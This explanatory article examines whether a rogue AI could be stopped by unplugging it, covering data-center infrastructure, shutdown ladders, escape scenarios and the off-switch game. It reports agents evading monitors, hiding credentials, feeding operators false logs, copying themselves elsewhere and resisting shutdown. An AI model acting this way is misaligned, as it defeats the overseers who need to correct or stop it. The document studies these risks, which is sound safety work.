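# Could we just unplug it? Shutting down a dangerous AI and the physical vulnerability of its hardware

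## What switching off an AI involves

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on machines that need electricity. When researchers warn about rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend, a common reply is that people could unplug it by cutting the power, closing the building or, as a last resort, destroying the hardware. In many settings this is correct. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a study of how AI might cause a catastrophe, accept that operators can disconnect a model on known infrastructure, revoke its permissions or shut down its hardware. They doubt that this would be enough if the dangerous activity extended beyond that one model or machine.

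Definitions of AI loss of control differ in a way that matters for unplugging. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, applies the term when human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI (one that can do many kinds of task), with potentially catastrophic results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the field, requires that the systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". By that standard, an incident that ends when someone pulls a plug would hardly count as a loss of control. RAND's definition is more useful here because it leaves open whether unplugging would work.

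### What exists when an AI runs

A trained model is stored as a file of numbers called weights, which are the strengths of the connections in an artificial neural network. During training, software adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are good enough. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch.

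Using the finished model, which engineers call inference, takes far less compute (the chips and servers available for AI work) than training it. A computer loads the weights into its chips' memory, takes in a question or instruction, and calculates an output. Each running instance is a copy, and anyone with the weights and enough compute can run many copies at once.

Most users never come near this hardware. Their requests travel over a network to a data center, a building full of connected servers, which sends back the answer. Turning off a phone therefore does nothing to the model behind the app, as *Can we just pull the plug?* points out on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about extinction risk from AI.

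Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025 after a run of software faults, shows how spread out one commercial model can be. Anthropic ran its Claude models on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google. Customers reached them through Anthropic's own interface or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. The models were too large for a single chip, so the company split them across tens of chips or more. Routing software sent each request to one of several pools of servers.

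One of the faults sent requests to the wrong pool, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of the traffic to one model. Anthropic needed about a month to find and fix it. The fix then took twelve days to reach all of the company's own platforms and Google's, and it was still rolling out on Amazon's when the postmortem appeared. A command to stop would have to reach the same scattered machines, some of them through other companies' services, though it is simpler than a repair and engineers would presumably hurry in an emergency.

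Agents complicate shutdown further. An agent is a model joined to software that lets it pursue a goal over many steps with tools such as a web browser, a memory and a command line. The model may run in one company's building while the software runs on a customer's computer, and the agent may hold accounts with a dozen other firms.

A model does not have to run where its developer trained it. Running a model takes much less compute than training it, so many more buildings could run a system than could have trained it, and those buildings tend to be smaller and harder to spot, as Colgan, Bradley and colleagues note in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab. Some developers also publish their models' weights for anyone to download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of shared research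 aims, treats the risks of such a release as irreversible. A hosting website can take the file down but cannot delete the copies people have already saved.

### Five meanings of "off"

"Switching it off" can refer to at least five different acts, and arguments about unplugging often slide from one to another.

The most limited kind of shutdown stops a single copy of an AI, much as a user closes a frozen program. Companies already sell kill switches (prepared ways to stop an AI quickly) that work at this level. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from the software company MuleSoft that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials (passwords and digital keys) that the agent needs. Copies of the same model keep running for other customers.

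A developer can also withdraw a model from service by no longer offering it to some or all users, while the servers stay on and do other work. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its newest models. Anthropic did not have to cut power to any servers to comply. The German broadcaster DW reported in July 2026 that a "kill switch" proposed in the US Congress would similarly have a company disable or throttle technical processes, with no physical switch. Withdrawal can also be partial. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but paying subscribers can still use it, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

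Most people picture switching off an AI as cutting the power to a building. Cutting all power would stop every copy of the AI in the building, along with everything else running there, including unrelated customers' work. Disconnecting the building from the grid is not enough, because data centers have backup batteries and generators.

A power cut also leaves the model intact. Chips lose the contents of their working memory when the current stops, so the calculation in progress disappears. The weights are on storage drives, which keep their data without electricity, and answering questions does not ordinarily alter them. Once power returns, an operator can load the weights again and run the same model. Any notes that an agent saved to disk are still there too, and someone who holds the weights in another city can start a copy while the power is still off.

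Preventing a restart for good would mean deleting every copy of the weights, and developers have reasons to keep them. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it has released for at least as long as the company exists, partly so that it could bring old models back. Olle Häggström objected in *On model weight preservation* that this could be reckless after an emergency shutdown, since an outsider might steal the weights, or the AI or a related system might smuggle them out. One response to the essay was that a company could store dangerous weights offline, as laboratories store smallpox. Offline storage prevents the weights from being taken over a network, but not by a dishonest employee. It also helps only if no other copies exist, which nobody can guarantee for a model whose weights are public.

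Finally, "off" can mean that the harm ends. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it is part of. Suppose an agent has created false accounts, moved money and given instructions that people or other programs are now carrying out. Shutting down its server may prevent the next such act, but the accounts stay open and the instructions can still be followed. People who propose pulling the plug want the harm to end, but cutting the power comes close to achieving that only when the system has done little outside its own building.

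### A ladder of responses

Cutting the power would rarely be the first response to an out-of-control AI. Colgan and colleagues list six possible responses in order, with grid disconnection last because it is the least precise and most costly. In their table, a deployer is a firm that uses someone else's model, a transit provider carries traffic between networks, an internet exchange point is a building where many networks connect, and a colocation operator rents out space in a data center.

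| Rung | Action | Who acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection, cancelled credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds accounts or keys that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer does not control |
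| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | Data center operator | The operator refuses, is out of reach or is compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Transit providers, internet exchange points, colocation operators | Many private parties hold the connections, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
| 6 | Disconnection from the electrical grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses compute outside the United States |

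The ladder ends at the power cut, and no rung deletes the weights or repairs what an agent has already done. Even complete success therefore leaves two of the five meanings of "off" unaddressed.

Grid disconnection matters only once the other measures have failed, which Colgan and colleagues think could happen in four ways. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons. It may be unable to act because the system is already operating on its own. The system may have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against the developer. Or the people responsible may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control.

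The white paper argues that these failures could all happen at once without extraordinary bad luck, because they are not independent when the AI is an adversary. A capable system could cause several together by feeding its operators false monitoring data, or by persuading and threatening the people who would otherwise order the shutdown. The argument is sound for a system that has both the skill and the inclination to do this, but it is much weaker for one that simply malfunctions, and the ladder offers several separate chances to stop such a system.

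The evidence behind the ladder is uneven. For the first two rungs, the white paper cites tests suggesting that agents may be able to evade monitoring, and agents that obtained and used credentials their operators didn't know about. In two events, data centers kept running after losing their grid connection, which supports the worry about backup power. No government has tried the whole sequence against a rogue AI. The analysis covers only US domestic authority, and concludes that under it officials could not lawfully cut the power fast enough.

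### What a successful shutdown requires

For unplugging to work, someone has to notice the danger in time, responders have to find and reach the hardware, and a person with authority has to give the order. Shutting the system down must also do less harm than letting it run. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that these conditions can be met, particularly for systems with clear boundaries and rehearsed shutdown procedures, but become harder to meet when a problem builds slowly or involves many components.

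Delay also undermines the other conditions. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. They also found no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Without one, an operator has to decide under pressure, with incomplete information, whether strange behavior justifies an outage.

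People can stop a system before they understand what is wrong with it, and automatic limits can take effect without a human decision. OpenAI moved toward this approach in 2026, after its agents escaped their intended controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reports that under the new procedure, a monitoring system alerts staff to dangerous behavior, and they must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This causes some needless interruptions, which a company can tolerate more easily in its own research than in a service that hospitals use.

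Deciding whether to shut down an AI involves comparing the harm of stopping it with the harm of leaving it running. An organization may have the legal right to shut a system down and physical access to its servers, yet still find shutdown close to impossible because it has no other way of doing the work. Independent fallback systems and staff who remember how to work without the AI reduce the harm of shutting it down.

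Sienicki and Sienicki gather these considerations into an expression for the capacity to intervene:

*C*<sub>int</sub> = *f*(*L*, *O*, *A*, *I*, *D*, *B*)

*L* is the ability to locate the process, *O* how observable its behavior is, *A* the availability of effective authority, *I* the ability to isolate or interrupt the relevant parts, *D* how far important functions depend on the system, and *B* the availability of independent fallbacks. The paper leaves the function *f* unspecified and measures none of its terms, so the formula is only a checklist. It does bring out that spare capacity can help by keeping a hospital running through the shutdown, but hurts when it consists of more copies of the system that responders are trying to stop.

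### Three cases

Whether the conditions hold depends mostly on where the system runs and what it can do. Much of the disagreement about unplugging is because people have different situations in mind.

An AI is easiest to switch off when it runs on known servers under the control of a company that wants it stopped. The company knows where the hardware is and has access to it, but it is still uncertain whether anyone will notice the problem and be willing to accept the consequences of acting on it.

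The second case is a moderately capable system on leased or hidden servers. Colgan and colleagues focus on a version of this case because officials would probably feel bound by legal obstacles here, whereas they might quickly override them in a civilizational emergency. In their invented example, a mid-sized firm licenses a developer's closed model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented data center space. The license gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or the machines it runs on. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospital systems and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It creates new credentials under the firm's legitimate billing account, so nobody has a full list of its access, and it gives the firm false logs.

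Here responders can identify the hardware, and cutting its power could help. If the operator had instead rented servers under false names, responders would have to find the machines first.

The hardest case is a highly capable system that has spread widely. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers extreme measures against such a system, including a worldwide internet shutdown, and judges that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably. Opinions differ on how seriously to take this case. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of the research, finds only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios, though it recommends continued monitoring as models become more autonomous. Anthropic, however, has said that its experiments suggest small models may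 be only months from being able to copy themselves onto household devices such as televisions and smart ovens. Such models would be widespread but not highly capable, so they would not present the hardest case.

A system can also move from one case to another while people are still deciding how to respond. Colgan and colleagues concede that pulling the plug is unlikely to work against an agent that can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. They add that some agents already seem able to transfer rapidly to almost any device. A slow legal process gives an agent more time to move. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) notes that the agent might have copied itself out of the building by the time a court ordered a disconnection.

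## Where the reply comes from and how each side argues it

People proposed destroying dangerous machines long before computers existed. Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863, described machines as a form of life that was evolving to replace humanity. Half in jest, Butler urged people to destroy every machine immediately. If that was impossible, he wrote, it proved that people had already become the machines' servants.

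Butler expanded the joke into three chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), which present "The Book of the Machines", a treatise by an imaginary professor. The professor estimates that people who lost every machine, tool and piece of clothing, and the knowledge of how to make more, would be extinct in six weeks. He therefore recommends destroying only the machines that people can do without. He also points to the miners, merchants and train crews who keep steam engines supplied with coal, and suspects that more people look after machines than look after other people. The Erewhonians follow his advice, and the resulting civil war kills half of them. After years of argument over a type of mangle used by washerwomen, they agree to scrap everything invented in the previous 271 years.

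The people in the novel know they can break a machine with a hammer, but they need the machines and cannot agree on which ones to give up.

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, mentioned turning off a machine's power in a BBC radio talk on May 15, 1951. No recording survives, but King's College, Cambridge, has the script, according to The Aperiodical's *I've re-recorded Alan Turing's "Can Computers Think?" radio broadcasts* (2018). Turing said that if a machine could think better than people did, they would feel greatly humbled as a species, even if they could keep it subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments". He considered the danger "remote but not astronomically remote". He did not examine whether turning off the power would work, because his subject at that point was human pride. In another talk from about the same time,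 he did not mention turning off the power. He said that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control, and cited *Erewhon*.

Norbert Wiener was the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His 1960 article in *Science*, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected the common belief that people can always interfere with a machine because they made it. His main evidence was a checkers program that adjusted its strategy using records of earlier games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it was clearly better than the person who had programmed it.

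Wiener thought that people might lack the information they needed to turn such a machine off in time. He did not suppose that the machine would guard its switch. A patient with locomotor ataxia has healthy muscles but cannot stand up, because the patient has no sense of where the limbs are. Likewise, if a machine handles information faster than its operators can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Wiener's industrial example was a bottle factory set to produce as much as possible, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner is ruined because news of the harm arrives too late, which can happen with a slow process as well as a fast one.

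### How the reply spread

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* that by 2019 "we can always just switch it off" was perhaps the most common response to AI risk among AI researchers. He based this on his impression of articles and conferences, not on a survey. He also presents Turing as having little faith in switching a machine off, which is more than Turing's 1951 talk supports.

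When the AI safety researcher Oliver Sourbut visited Britain's foreign ministry to discuss AI, one of the officials' key questions was whether people could just unplug a system that became too dangerous. Sourbut's *Can't we just unplug it?* is a written version of his answer.

Critics have sometimes made the reply sound cruder than its defenders intended. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong, lists the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the science writer Michael Shermer and the economics blogger Noah Smith among the skeptics, and sums up their view as "Just turn the computer off, bro". A reader objected that Aaronson had asked only how GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 in particular was supposed to kill everyone. That is a reasonable question about a product that runs on its maker's servers, and an argument about a vastly superhuman successor does not answer it.

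The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson has expressed a related skepticism. InformationWeek's *DOS Won't Hunt* describes a conference keynote in which he dismissed the idea of mechanized AI overlords. As host of the American Museum of Natural History's *2018 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate*, he gave a different reason for doubt, which was that people do not understand their own consciousness and so cannot assume that a clever enough computer will acquire it. Two of the panelists, the computer scientist Michael Wellman and the physicist Max Tegmark, answered that a machine's consciousness need not affect how it treats people. Tegmark gave the example of a heat-seeking missile, which is dangerous without having any feelings. Others have credited Tyson with the unplugging reply itself, and with a later change of mind, but neither appears in the two statements described here. At the 2018 debate,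 an audience member took for granted that pulling the plug would work and asked whether doing so to an AI that came to kill you would be murder.

President Trump has offered a version of the reply as reassurance. In remarks Axios quoted in September 2026, he said of robots that people would "always have something to stop them", which he called "a little gear". Axios countered that powerful systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull.

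In the same month, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised the idea of mandatory kill switches, according to *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall's article in *Scientific American*. A researcher had just resigned from Clark's company over existential risk, and its chief executive was calling for slower progress. Some people worried about AI were now asking for the off switch that others had long cited as a reason not to worry. Mark Nitzberg, who directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, told Hall that such a switch for AI is still "more of an aspiration than a reality".

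### The case for unplugging

The best argument for the reply starts from what an AI needs to run. Leading models depend on large numbers of specialized chips, which sit in buildings with addresses, electricity contracts, cooling equipment and staff. At the 2018 debate, Ruchir Puri of IBM said that the human brain uses 20 watts and a single graphics chip about 250, and that one narrow task took thousands of such chips. Puri was explaining why human-level AI seemed far off, but the comparison also shows that an AI would be easier to deprive of power than a human would. The chips in today's AI data centers each draw considerably more than 250 watts.

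Software needs people or robots to replace a burnt-out transformer or guard a door. Michael Vermeer, the RAND researcher who studied extreme measures against a rogue AI, told Hall that many actions require being in the physical world. An AI that killed its human helpers or frightened them away would soon lose its electricity. Butler's professor saw the miners and stokers as proof that people had become servants, but a defender of the reply can argue that these same workers control the fuel supply.

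Even some accounts of an AI takeover concede much of this. In the scenario in *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, the AI can kill people easily, but automating the economy to run without them is hard. The AI first secretly takes control of its developer and rival laboratories, then spends years letting companies and governments build robots for industry and war. During those years, somebody could discover the plot and stop it. One reader argued that keeping robot factories, drones and virus laboratories under human control would block the scenario before its last step, however intelligent the AI was. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* replies that people would willingly hand over this control because automation would be profitable and countries that refused it would fall behind.

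John Giannandrea, then head of search and AI at Google, argued at the American Museum of Natural History that seven or eight billion people who talk and cooperate are far more powerful than a single artificial general intelligence (an AI able to do any intellectual task a person can). Wellman answered that speech conveys information very slowly, and that computers working together can exchange far more. This weakens Giannandrea's point if many copies of a system cooperate, though people would not need to talk much to cut off one building.

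Once responders know which servers to disconnect, disconnecting them is simple. Making a local cutoff switch is "probably technically trivial", Vermeer told Hall: "You literally unplug a cable." He believes that local measures could be enough for the kinds of incident seen so far, but that doing the same worldwide would be "almost impossible", which fits his earlier RAND finding. Defenders and critics who cite Vermeer may therefore both be citing him correctly.

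It is enough for the reply if people notice a dangerous system and act while it is still confined to hardware they control; it does not have to hold against every imaginable intelligence. Clumsy systems will probably misbehave before skilled ones do, so people should get some warning and practice. Besides the conditions that any shutdown must meet, the argument assumes that capable AI will keep needing large installations and that machines will keep depending on human labor. Both could change within a few years, so the reply could be right in 2026 but wrong later.

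### Six properties that make a system hard to unplug

Sourbut lists six properties that make a system hard to stop, whether or not it wants to prevent its own shutdown. Some undermine people's physical ability to stop it and others their willingness to do so. Each raises questions that evidence can help settle.

| Property | Why unplugging fails | What it undermines | Evidence that would bear on it |
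|---|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | The harm arrives before anyone can react | Physical ability | Time from first warning to serious harm, compared with the time a shutdown takes |
| Imperceptibility | People miss the system's growing power, or see the power but not the danger | Both | How often monitoring catches an AI that hides what it is doing |
| Robustness | The system has no single point of failure, so responders must find and disable many parts | Physical ability | How many sites can run the system, and whether anyone has a full list of them |
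| Dependence | Shutdown would damage things that people value | Willingness | The cost of outages and the quality of the fallbacks |
| Defense | Weapons, hacking, propaganda or legal protection deter or block the attempt | Both | Whether AI can gain control of weapons, and how well it persuades people |
| Expansionism | The system copies itself or grows faster than people can remove it | Physical ability | Whether a model can move to new machines and keep itself running there |

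Imperceptibility belongs on both sides because it covers two failures. If a system gathers power unseen, people may find out only when they can no longer stop it. If they can see its power but think its aims are harmless, the switch still works but nobody uses it. Sourbut adds that watching a system's behavior from outside can never give a general guarantee about what it will do next. Some understanding of its inner workings is necessary, and researchers had too little understanding of large neural networks to detect goals or intentions in them. Wiener's bottle factory is also an example of imperceptibility.

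Software engineers already treat a single point of failure as a serious design flaw, and they routinely plan for what happens if someone pulls the power on some of their machines. Sourbut saw no clear remedy, since customers want services that stay up. But spare machines mainly obstruct outsiders, since a company knows where its own are. Redundancy becomes a real barrier once the system runs on machines the company does not know about, or once the owner refuses to help.

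Dependence makes it unclear who "we" are in "we can just unplug it." Shutting down a system that is too big to fail would wreck other things, and the people who care about those things would have a reason to oppose it. In Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, people getting rid of their machines argued for years over whether to spare a mangle that washerwomen used. Sourbut compares the problem to climate policy, where agreement has been hard to reach even though the harm is fairly clear. The harm from AI is more disputed, so agreement should be harder still.

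The essay especially emphasizes expansionism because it tends to bring other properties with it. Exponential growth is hard to notice at first and then very fast, and if some copies are destroyed, others remain. Often people can only wait for such processes to run out of fuel, as with some wildfires, or learn to live with them, as with endemic diseases. Sourbut thought that licensing and monitoring compute might help, but would probably come too late if a self-copying system was already loose.

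Developers have commercial reasons to build fast, reliable systems that customers depend on, so three of the six properties could appear even if no AI is hostile. Sourbut expected concealment, defense and expansion mainly later, in systems that understood their own situation, though human error or malice could produce them sooner. He expected the earliest obstacle to be the damage a shutdown would cause, including the distress of people emotionally attached to an AI.

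According to the essay, any one of the six can suffice if a system has enough of it. But Sourbut gives no thresholds or measurements, so the list is most useful as a guide to what researchers should measure.

### The answer from Yudkowsky and Soares

On the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the stronger claim that companies will not pull the plug in time and that a sufficiently smart AI would have left before the companies tried.

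The argument about companies is that they may be unwilling to stop their AI models, because doing so means giving up revenue. Yudkowsky and Soares say that companies have repeatedly observed models planning to steal their own weights and have explained it away each time, saying either that the model was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was too contrived to count. They argue that if this pattern continues, only the models' limited ability prevents an escape, and companies keep increasing that ability.

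People can check this claim against the historical record. The companies' defense may be partly sound, since behavior in a staged test does not always appear in ordinary use. OpenAI also tightened its alarm procedures after its agents compromised Hugging Face, which shows that a company can respond to an incident without dismissing it, although a new procedure costs much less than withdrawing a product. The useful evidence is how companies respond to warnings that are expensive to act on.

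The argument about escape is mainly about where the AI is physically running. Yudkowsky and Soares say a smarter-than-human AI would hide its plans until it could escape, and its operators might not notice when it became able to. By the time they did, it might have code running elsewhere on the internet, a refuge in a rogue state's data center, or smaller and more efficient copies on stolen computers.

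This story depends on several separate claims. The AI must have a reason to leave, hide that reason from its overseers, get its weights out or build a substitute, and find machines that nobody will switch off. The smaller copies matter most to the case for unplugging, which assumes that a dangerous AI needs a large building. Cutting the power to known data centers would miss a much smaller model that could do comparable damage, but those data centers remain the right target if shrinking a model also removes what made it dangerous.

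Russell reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. He argues that a superintelligent system would already have thought of the off switch and taken steps against it, because it could not achieve its objective while switched off. In his comparison, people could no more switch it off than they could beat AlphaGo, the program that defeated the world's best Go players, by putting stones on the right squares. Anyone in the room could have stopped AlphaGo by turning off its computer, because AlphaGo could plan only moves on the board. Russell is talking about a system that plans in the real world and can take the switch into account.

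How far greater intelligence would overcome an AI's physical dependence is an empirical question, but testing it directly would require building a system that people might be unable to stop. Researchers can test weaker systems for component skills, such as evading monitors or copying themselves to new machines, but both sides then have to extrapolate from the results. A failed escape attempt is evidence that the safeguards worked against that model, but weaker evidence that they would work against the next one.

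The two halves of Yudkowsky and Soares's answer apply to different periods. If an AI can leave unnoticed, the company's willingness to unplug it hardly matters. That willingness matters earlier, while unplugging the AI would still stop it, and the physical case for the reply is also strongest then.

Vermeer is pessimistic about that period too, even though he regards a local switch as trivial to make. He told Hall that companies with a switch would still have little incentive to use it, because a shutdown would hurt their operations and their competitive position. Nitzberg worries that people may have to decide before they have all the information, much as Wiener feared in 1960. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, thinks companies need to settle in advance how they will respond when something goes wrong, and said that without the right policies "they have no prayer".

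## Why an AI with goals might resist being switched off

Russell's claim that a capable system would take steps against its off switch goes back to an argument about goals that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made in *The Basic AI Drives*, posted in 2007 and published in 2008. Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", including self-protection. By "drives" he meant tendencies that appear unless designers deliberately counteract them.

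*AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript Omohundro published in 2009, gives the example of a robot built to play chess. If someone turns the robot off, it plays no more chess, which is a very bad outcome judged by its goal. A robot that can foresee this and do something about it will therefore try to prevent it. He expected it to copy itself onto other machines as well. A goal of forecasting the weather would lead to the same behavior. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro wrote that his nine-year-old nephew followed the logic easily, though adults in his audiences had stood up red in the face to dispute it.

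Russell summarized the argument on a slide in the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell Workshop* (2017) as "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The robot in this example doesn't fear death or get anything out of being alive. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, Russell called the wish to survive a logical consequence of having a purpose and "not innate". Philosophers call the general idea instrumental convergence, because many different final goals make the same intermediate steps useful.

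A system could also come to value its own operation directly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent whose task is to shut itself down. If the agent learns to treat each step toward shutdown as rewarding in itself, it may stay on to keep collecting the rewards.

In a 2019 online exchange, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell imagined a toy problem in which an agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The agent will press the button however small the risk that the human switches it off. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation".

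The agent presses the button that stops the human from interfering only because doing so carries no penalty. Suppose the coffee is worth 10 and the human has a 1% chance of interfering. Pressing the button then gains the agent 0.1 on average, so a penalty of 1 for harming the human would be enough to deter it. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, gave five reasons for disagreeing with Russell, according to The Next Web (2019). The first was that once the robot has brought the coffee, survival is no longer useful to it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) accepts this point about coffee but applies the concern to broad goals that take years to achieve.

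### The off-switch game

Russell and three colleagues at Berkeley turned the argument into a small mathematical model. In the game that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analyze in *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human is *U*. The robot's aim is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what *U* is. It can do one of three things:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human, which yields the average value of the action, E[*U*].
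- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can defer, meaning that it proposes the action and waits. A human who judges perfectly will allow the action if *U* is positive and switch the robot off if *U* is negative, so deferring yields E[max(*U*, 0)].

Suppose the robot thinks *U* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Deferring is worth 4 more because the human's veto removes a 40% chance of losing 10. Deferring to a perfect judge is never worse than acting at once or switching itself off, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Such a robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working.

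In a different case, the AI is sure of a goal of its own that the human would veto, and achieving it is worth 10 to the AI. Deferring yields 0 and acting yields 10. The human's decision no longer gives the AI any information it can use, so the off switch is only an obstacle.

The table adds some cases in between, in which the human makes the wrong call with a fixed probability.

| Situation | Act at once | Switch itself off | Defer |
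|---|---|---|---|
| AI 60% sure the action is good, human never errs | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| AI 60% sure, human errs 20% of the time | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| AI 60% sure, human errs half the time | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| AI 95% sure, human errs 10% of the time | 9 | 0 | 8.5 |
| AI certain the action is good, human errs 5% of the time | 10 | 0 | 9.5 |
| AI has its own goal, which the human would veto | 10 | 0 | 0 |

When the possible gains and losses are equal in size, an AI does better by deferring to a human only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the AI believes itself to be. People would sometimes want a machine to overrule a less reliable human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But an AI that is confident and mistaken makes the same calculation, so it treats a person's attempt to stop it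 as a human error and carries on.

Even a little human error can give a confident AI reason to act without asking. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) considers a digital assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel. The assistant estimates that the booking's value to its owner is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking an owner who always answers correctly is worth 40.5. If more than about 1.2% of the owner's answers are misleading, the assistant does better by booking without asking, and people mishear, change their minds and deceive themselves more often than that.

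Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. An assistant that defers gives up the option of booking after the user says no, while one that asks only to get information may still book.

Even a human who reasons perfectly may lack information that the AI has. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) imagine an assistant with code for deleting files. The assistant knows which version of the operating system the code was written for, but only the human knows which version is running. Running the older code on the wrong system does little harm, but running the newer code on the wrong system crashes the computer. The pair averages 1 point if the assistant always asks, and 1.75 if it runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. Giving the human more information does not reliably fix this, because in some versions of the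 game it makes the best-performing assistant defer to the human less.

Designers could respond by making an AI very unsure of what people want, but an AI that is too unsure is of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the AI can choose from. They also assumed that the human's decision is the AI's only source of information about *U*. If the AI could learn about *U* another way, it might disable the switch first and find out afterwards.

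### Do trained models have such goals?

All of this assumes a system that picks actions by how well they serve a goal. *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, an essay from Human Progress, argues that people expect machines to cling to life because evolution made people do so. It points out that no chess program resists being turned off just before checkmate. This shows that not every program with an objective will defend itself. But chess programs and AlphaGo can plan only moves on the board, while Omohundro's robot can also take its plug into account.

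Current language models can reason about their own shutdown, so the more important question is whether they pursue any goal consistently. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's error is random variation and how much is a consistent lean in one direction. The longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more random their failures became. In several settings, larger models were more erratic than smaller ones. Hägele and colleagues expect AI failures to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. An erratic system might ignore a stop command, but it would be poor at planning ways to prevent one.

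*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reviews contrary evidence. Larger models have more consistent preferences, and developers increasingly train for consistency, although models' personas still drift over long sessions. A model can have fairly stable preferences and still fail in unpredictable ways. Drift would make a months-long plan hard to sustain, but companies want agents that can stay on a long task, so they have a reason to train models not to drift.

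The philosopher David Thorstad grants that models may have goals, but argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that an AI that values finishing its work may also value respecting people's wishes. Nobody can say which value would prevail without knowing how much weight the AI gives each. A catastrophe would also defeat many of the goals an AI might have, and a request to stop is evidence that something is wrong. Thorstad compares the AI to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the ground but drops it when told to.

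The comparison is aimed at a theorem by another philosopher, Elliott Thornley. His *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves that agents meeting some harmless-looking conditions will often try to stop their shutdown button from being pressed, or to get it pressed. One condition is that the agent cares only about outcomes, not about whether it tampered with the button to get them. Thorstad replies that an agent that cares about obeying requests would not meet this condition. So the disagreement is largely about whether training makes an agent care about obeying requests, and whether it would still care in situations unlike its training.

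Krakovna and Kramar tried to answer this mathematically in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). Training checks an AI's behavior only in the situations that come up during training, so many different goals fit that behavior. For any such goal that favors shutting down in some new situation, one can swap the rewards around to construct *n* other goals that fit equally well but favor staying on, where *n* is the number of lasting alternatives to shutdown. If *n* is 9, at least 90% of the goals in this comparison favor staying on.

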